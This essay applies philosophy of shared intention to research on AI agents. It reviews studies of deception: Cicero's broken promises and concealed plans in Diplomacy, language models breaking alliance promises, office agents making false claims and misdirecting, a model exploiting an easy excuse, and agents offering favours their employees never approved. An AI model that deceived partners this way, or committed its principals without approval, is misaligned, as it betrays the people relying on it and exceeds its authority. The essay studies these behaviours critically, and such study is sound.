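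AI systems can meet some conditions weaker than *common knowledge*, and Yao's claim that they can't take part in common knowledge itself is too hasty. Action-stamped common belief, as Friedenberg and Halpern define it, requires no conscious experience, and one of the partners in their earthquake example is a robot. Ana and the software agent could have this kind of belief if each acted only when confident that both would do their parts. This requires the agent to have sufficiently stable beliefs, which a model whose apparent beliefs shift with the context may lack. But designers can improve stability, for instance by having the agent keep a record of who has agreed to do what. That record may mislead Ana if the agent conceals what it is doing. Deception is therefore the greater obstacle, although Ana may have all the beliefs she needs to act even if she is deceived.

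*Commitment* means different things to computer scientists and to Gilbert. To have a joint persistent goal, the system would have to keep working when a more rewarding task came along, or tell Ana that it had stopped without waiting for her to ask. A confirmation on Monday is weak evidence that it would do either. An agent that loses its record of the job overnight violates the same requirement as one that silently quits, although it deceives nobody. Better memory would help the forgetful agent meet the requirement, but it might only help a deceptive agent keep its lies consistent.

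On Gilbert's account, the difficulty is whether software can be ready to owe anyone anything, not that it lacks an intention to paint. If it stops work on Wednesday, Ana will probably complain to the company that operates it, which can apologise, refund her money or send someone to finish the wall. If anyone has a joint commitment with her, it is more plausibly the company than the software.

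## What experiments with AI agents show about honesty and joint plans

In the board game Diplomacy, players need partners they cannot fully trust. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War, and whoever gains a majority of the territories called supply centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all submit their orders at once. One player's unit can support another's, so players often need an ally to take a territory, but the rules don't require anyone to keep their promises.

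### How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level while negotiating in ordinary English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe its two main parts, a planning module that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. Before Cicero wrote to another player, the planning module supplied planned moves for both of them, which the researchers called an "intent", and the language model wrote a message to fit. Cicero's half of the intent was the move it currently planned to play. The other player's half was the move that was best for Cicero among those the player was likely to make.

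To train the language model, the researchers had to label millions of messages from old games with the moves they were about. Diplomacy players lie, so the moves they made would often have been the wrong labels. The researchers trained the labelling model only on situations where an automatic lie detector classified the player as honest. Experts later checked Cicero's messages in 126 game situations and found 93% of them consistent with its plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but not the plan. One filter removed some of the messages that contradicted the plan. Another removed messages that would make the planned move less successful, for instance by warning a player of an attack, so Cicero could conceal a hostile plan without saying anything false about it.

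Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people who didn't know they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double their average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's planning was also responsive, in that it adjusted to what people told it. In one test, Cicero played France and proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero moved its fleet away and began to move its armies off the coast. When England answered that it couldn't trust Cicero, the armies stayed where they were and the fleet attacked. Within a single turn, Cicero often found moves for itself and a partner that meshed.

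It was also open to sidestepping its partners. Cicero chose the move *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Here u(a) is how good Cicero expects the move to be for itself, and τ(a) is the probability that a model of human play gives the move after the conversation so far. Suppose Cicero has promised England peace, and the model now gives keeping the peace a hundred times the probability of attacking. The second term then favours peace by 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. If Cicero expects to gain more than that by attacking, it attacks. The promise makes an attack slightly less attractive but doesn't rule it out. In this respect Cicero resembles Ana when she leaves Ben's tins alone only because swapping them wouldn't benefit her.

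### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Bakhtin and colleagues reported that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this with messages from Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, decided with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero also agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. After its servers failed for ten minutes, Cicero told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

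Cicero could have broken the agreement about the zone without sending an insincere message. It recomputed its plan after every message it sent or received, and played the latest version. So a message could match the plan when Cicero sent it and be false by the end of the turn, and nothing required Cicero to tell England that the plan had changed. Promises about later turns were weaker still, because that part of the intent came from a model that imitated human players rather than from the planning module.

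The North Sea promise is harder to excuse. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero made it after planning the attack with Germany, so it hadn't simply changed its mind. The language model may have written a message that contradicted Cicero's plan, since the filter for such messages caught only about 65% of them in a test. Park and colleagues would still count this as deception if it were part of a systematic pattern, because their definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. But whether Cicero ever planned to keep the promise affects whether it and England ever shared an intention. They might have shared one for a few minutes if Cicero had planned to defend England and then dropped the plan. If it never had such a plan, England was in the same position as Ana with a sham partner.

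These examples show that Cicero misled people but not how often. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, who marked the messages they considered lies. The researchers also used a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the players' orders. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. Both papers can be right, since Cicero could betray its allies but do so less than people do.

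Wongkamjan and colleagues count a commitment as broken whenever a promised move is missing from the final orders, even if the player made an honest mistake. They also count a player as persuaded when the player gives up a planned move for one that another player suggested, which is a measure of responsiveness in planning. Neither measure shows whether a player who kept a promise would have broken it for a slightly better offer.

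### When two players share an intention

Suppose England offers to support a German move into Sweden, and Germany accepts. Only one of them can win the game, so their long-term plans don't mesh. But they can still share an intention for one turn, much as chess players share an intention to play. On Bratman's conditions, they share one if each intends that Germany take Sweden through both their orders, and this is common knowledge between them. Germany's acceptance isn't enough if Germany has already decided to attack Norway.

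Two Diplomacy players stop sharing an intention when one of them drops it, perhaps silently and a minute before the deadline. Gilbert, however, would say that if both were ready to be committed, the shared intention survives and the traitor violates it. That condition is hard to meet in Diplomacy, because everyone knows that the rules allow betrayal and many players may be ready to commit themselves only for as long as it suits them.

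The orders are better evidence than the messages, because each player submits orders without seeing the other's. If England orders the support and Germany orders the move, each has relied on the other. Matching orders still don't prove that they share an intention, since each player might have predicted the other's move without caring whether the other intended it. On this evidence, Cicero plausibly shared an intention with Germany to attack in the North Sea, but is unlikely to have shared one with England to defend it.

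### Promises by later language models

Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy, but Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play it (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). They examined promises made by four models, each of which played France in eight games. Another language model found the promises in the messages and checked whether the next orders kept them. The table gives the percentage of each kind of promise that the models broke, rounded to the nearest whole number.

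| Model | To defend or not attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34 | 25 | 62 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 10 | 60 | 66 |
| Kimi K2 | 49 | 30 | 62 | 72 |
| Mistral Small | 29 | 23 | 78 | 76 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their freedom. But a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas it has to write a correct order to support a unit. The study counts a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models often got support orders wrong, so some of the apparent betrayals were probably failed attempts to help. The automatic judges also agreed only moderately when the researchers compared them on 50 messages. The table therefore shows that a partner could not count on these models' promises of active help, but it does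 not show that the models were treacherous. It measures commitment by results and does not test openness to sidestepping.

Talking may have restrained one model. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2's score by 3.1 points when nobody could send messages, but by only 0.65 when they could, a difference that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, its agreements limited what it was willing to do. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports a similar drop in an earlier OpenAI model, o1, but suggests that the volume of conversation overwhelmed it.

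*SPIN-Bench* also found that more than 98% of the models' negotiation messages matched their stated objectives. This is consistent with the high rates of broken promises, because a message can fit a player's objectives and still promise a move that the player doesn't make. The models did badly on responsiveness, because they often failed to change their strategies after a betrayal or a new alliance. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticises many such studies for emphasising how games end and neglecting the negotiation itself. The negotiation matters more than the outcome for shared intention, since a player can win by ignoring every partner.

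### An office where nobody asked the agents to lie

Unlike Diplomacy players, office workers generally don't expect deceit. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which four employees leave their personal AI agents to divide up the next round of work. The agents read their employees' private messages and calendars and negotiate in a shared chat channel. Two tasks each need a data scientist, one to work with Bob, the engineer, and the other with Dan, the product manager. The data scientists, Alice and Carol, both privately refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Each has confided in a colleague, but not in the other.

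The agents have only a broad instruction to handle the planning and a standing instruction not to reveal or hint at anything private. Dan's agent keeps asking anyone who refuses a task what the actual obstacle is. Alice's agent can give a false or misleading reason, reveal her wish to avoid Bob, refuse to explain, or accept the task with Bob. Carol's agent has the same options, and at most one of the two agents can get what its employee wants.

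Unlike Ward and colleagues, Taraz and colleagues define deception by behaviour, without referring to intention. They say an agent attempts to deceive another if it systematically tries to make the other believe something false. The agent may make a *false claim*, which its own information contradicts, such as that Alice is especially well suited to the task with Dan. Or it may *misdirect* by offering a true consideration as if it were the real reason.

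The experiment tested seven open-weight models with readable reasoning, from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families, and two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model controlled all the agents in ten runs. Of the 140 open-weight agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Among these, 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected, so 107 (79%) deceived someone. Four of the 20 Claude Opus 5 agents made false claims, but most misdirected instead. Two of the 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made false claims, and 11 made no deceptive statement.

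Taraz and colleagues also varied the instruction about confidentiality. Each row's percentages are out of 140 open-weight agents, and the same agent can both deceive and reveal.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Only misdirected | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Standard | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

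A stronger confidentiality instruction protected the secret, but more agents deceived when given any such instruction than when given none. Telling agents never to lie didn't help either. With that rule, 30 of 100 made false claims, compared with 28 of 100 without it. In the main experiment, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims first acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those 20 then found arguments to dismiss their doubt.

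Only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks validly filled. In 65 runs both agents wanted the task with Dan, and one of them gave way in only 11 of those. These results are the clearest evidence about mesh in these experiments. Ana and Ben also began with incompatible plans for the colour, but they were willing to settle it, whereas most of these agents kept to their plans until time ran out. Deception may not have caused the deadlock, though, because an agent that honestly refuses to explain itself can also block the work. And since Alice has good reason to avoid Bob, an agent that gave way for the sake of the team might have served her badly.

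A shared intention can survive lies about motive, but the agents used their misleading reasons to settle who would get which task, as Ben did when he said the shop had no red paint. So they also failed to be responsive in planning. There is less evidence about commitment. The agents usually refused to toss a coin to settle the matter, and in one of the two runs where they did, the loser kept its claim. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents offered the other side a favour, such as help with a review, that their employee had never approved.

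Taraz and colleagues also tested whether agents would use an easy excuse. A colleague called George asks whether Alice is free at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes the same time for the first meeting on his task. In eight of ten runs, GPT-5.6 Sol presented George's meeting as fixed and gave it as the reason Alice couldn't work with Bob. When Alice didn't want to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked George to reschedule. This model had often been honest in the main experiment, so an agent's honesty in one situation is weak evidence that it has ruled out deception in another. However, the excuse experiment used the strong confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the difference.

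### Honest agents that make deception pay

One might hope to improve such groups by adding agents that never lie. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulate this with simple programs, not language models or people. Each of 900 agents is a deceiver, a truth-teller or an investigator, which is honest and also pays to check what others say. In the main experiment, their payoffs work out as follows, with the row agent's payoff in each cell:

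| | Meets deceiver | Meets truth-teller | Meets investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

Deceivers do better than truth-tellers, truth-tellers do better than investigators because checking lowers investigators' earnings, and investigators do better than deceivers. Agents tend to copy the strategy of whoever is doing better. An agent that earns 0.1 less than its neighbour copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability of about 0.73. The population therefore tends to cycle, with each strategy becoming more common and then less common in turn.

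Song and colleagues then fixed some agents as permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators. On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, making 13% of the agents permanent truth-tellers raised the share of deceivers among the rest to about 85%, while making 29% of the agents permanent investigators raised the share of truth-tellers among the rest to 66%. In networks where a few agents have many connections, far fewer permanent agents were needed to reach similar shares. With 2% permanent truth-tellers, deceivers reached about 89% of the others, and with 1% permanent investigators, truth-tellers reached about 74%. Going beyond these levels often weakened the effect.

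Permanent truth-tellers are easy victims, and deceivers who exploit them do well enough that others copy them. Investigators make deception less worthwhile, as Ben does by marking his paint tins, though the simulation makes the favorable assumption that they never make mistakes. Its permanent agents never change strategy, but they aren't committed to any partner or plan. The study is relevant to openness to exploiting a partner, but it doesn't test mesh or responsiveness in planning because the agents have no joint plans.

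### When the person takes advantage

People may exploit an honest machine as deceivers exploit people who tell the truth. *Algorithm exploitation* (Jurgis Karpus et al., 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played simple economic games with either a person or an AI agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players do well if both cooperate, but each does even better by defecting while the other cooperates. Participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people, but they cooperated less with the AI agents in games where doing so served their own interests, and only in those games. So they were taking advantage of a partner they expected to be kind, rather than protecting themselves from one they distrusted.

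Karpus and different co-authors later compared participants in the United States and Japan in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025). Those in the United States again exploited artificial agents more than people, but those in Japan treated the two much more alike, so the tendency isn't a fixed human reaction to machines.

These experiments measure how willing players are to take advantage of a partner. They don't test whether partners' subplans mesh or whether partners respond to each other in planning, because the players choose between a few fixed options and have no subplans to adjust. They also give no direct evidence about long projects, in which a person might come to rely on a machine's help. But they are evidence against assuming that the machine is always the unreliable partner. Ana might keep every promise she makes to Ben and still tell her software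 agent that a job is urgent when it isn't, or cancel its orders without considering the plan they were part of.

### A warning from research on apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals the AI's developers don't want, is repeating the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as a new combination of words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues complain that studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and clear criteria for scheming, and describe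 results in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence doesn't support.

The complaint about anecdotes applies to Park and colleagues, whose case against Cicero rests on selected messages. They also repeat a well-known story in which GPT-4 pretended to have impaired vision so that a worker would solve an online puzzle for it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and had browsed the web for the model. The North Sea messages are better evidence than the GPT-4 story, because Cicero wrote them in an ordinary game and their order is informative. But one game can't show how often Cicero behaved this way.

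Wongkamjan and colleagues answer this complaint by counting lies and broken commitments and comparing Cicero with people. Duffy and colleagues also count broken promises, but don't estimate how many the models would break through incompetence alone. One way to estimate this might be to count how often a model breaks promises it has every reason to keep. Song and colleagues' network study has stated hypotheses and controlled comparisons, but they programmed the deceivers to deceive, so it can't show whether real AI systems tend to do so.

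The *Trilemma* study gives the fullest answer, with rates for nine models, a behavioural definition and a proper control in the version with George's meeting. Many agents deceived even without a confidentiality instruction, so that instruction can't be the whole explanation. But Summerfield and colleagues also object to contrived stories that close off the innocent options, and the researchers removed the only other data scientist and had Dan's agent press for reasons. An agent could still give way or refuse to explain, so the objection is less serious. Taraz and colleagues accept that a single scenario can't show how often agents deceive people elsewhere.

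Summerfield and colleagues add that deception requires an agent to mislead another while privately representing the truth. The 20 agents that acknowledged their false claims come closest to meeting this requirement, but a model's written reasoning may not faithfully record what produced its answer.

### Sharing an intention or imitating people who do

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that many AI agents had coordinated through a shared message board. Such coordination could come from a shared intention or from imitation. Language models learn from text in which people make plans together, so they can produce phrases like "let's split this up" without having a shared intention. They may also copy what the last agent did. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that fluent interaction doesn't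 establish shared understanding. An agent may give a plausible account of a partner's intentions without keeping track of them or revising the account when the evidence changes.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which some copies exchanged real messages about moves and others received random messages from old games. The real messages added only about 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect may have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The same control would help in studying agents on a message board. If they coordinated just as well with irrelevant messages, their talk of a common plan would explain little of their coordination.

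If the content did matter, researchers could remove one agent halfway through and see what the others do. Agents that only copy one another would continue with the same kinds of action and leave the missing agent's work undone. Agents that intend the joint result should notice this, and one of them should do the work or raise the problem with the rest. Researchers could also tell a single agent that the plan has become impossible. An imitator would have no example of how to respond, since the others would still be working, but a partner with a joint persistent goal would tell the others before it stopped.

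Passing both tests would be evidence of responsiveness and commitment, but not that the agents had ruled out bypassing one another. To test this, researchers would have to offer one agent a better result for secretly overriding another's part of the plan, and make sure that it had no reason to expect discovery. They would need to repeat the offer with different wording and stakes, since GPT-5.6 Sol was often honest until it had a convenient excuse not to be.
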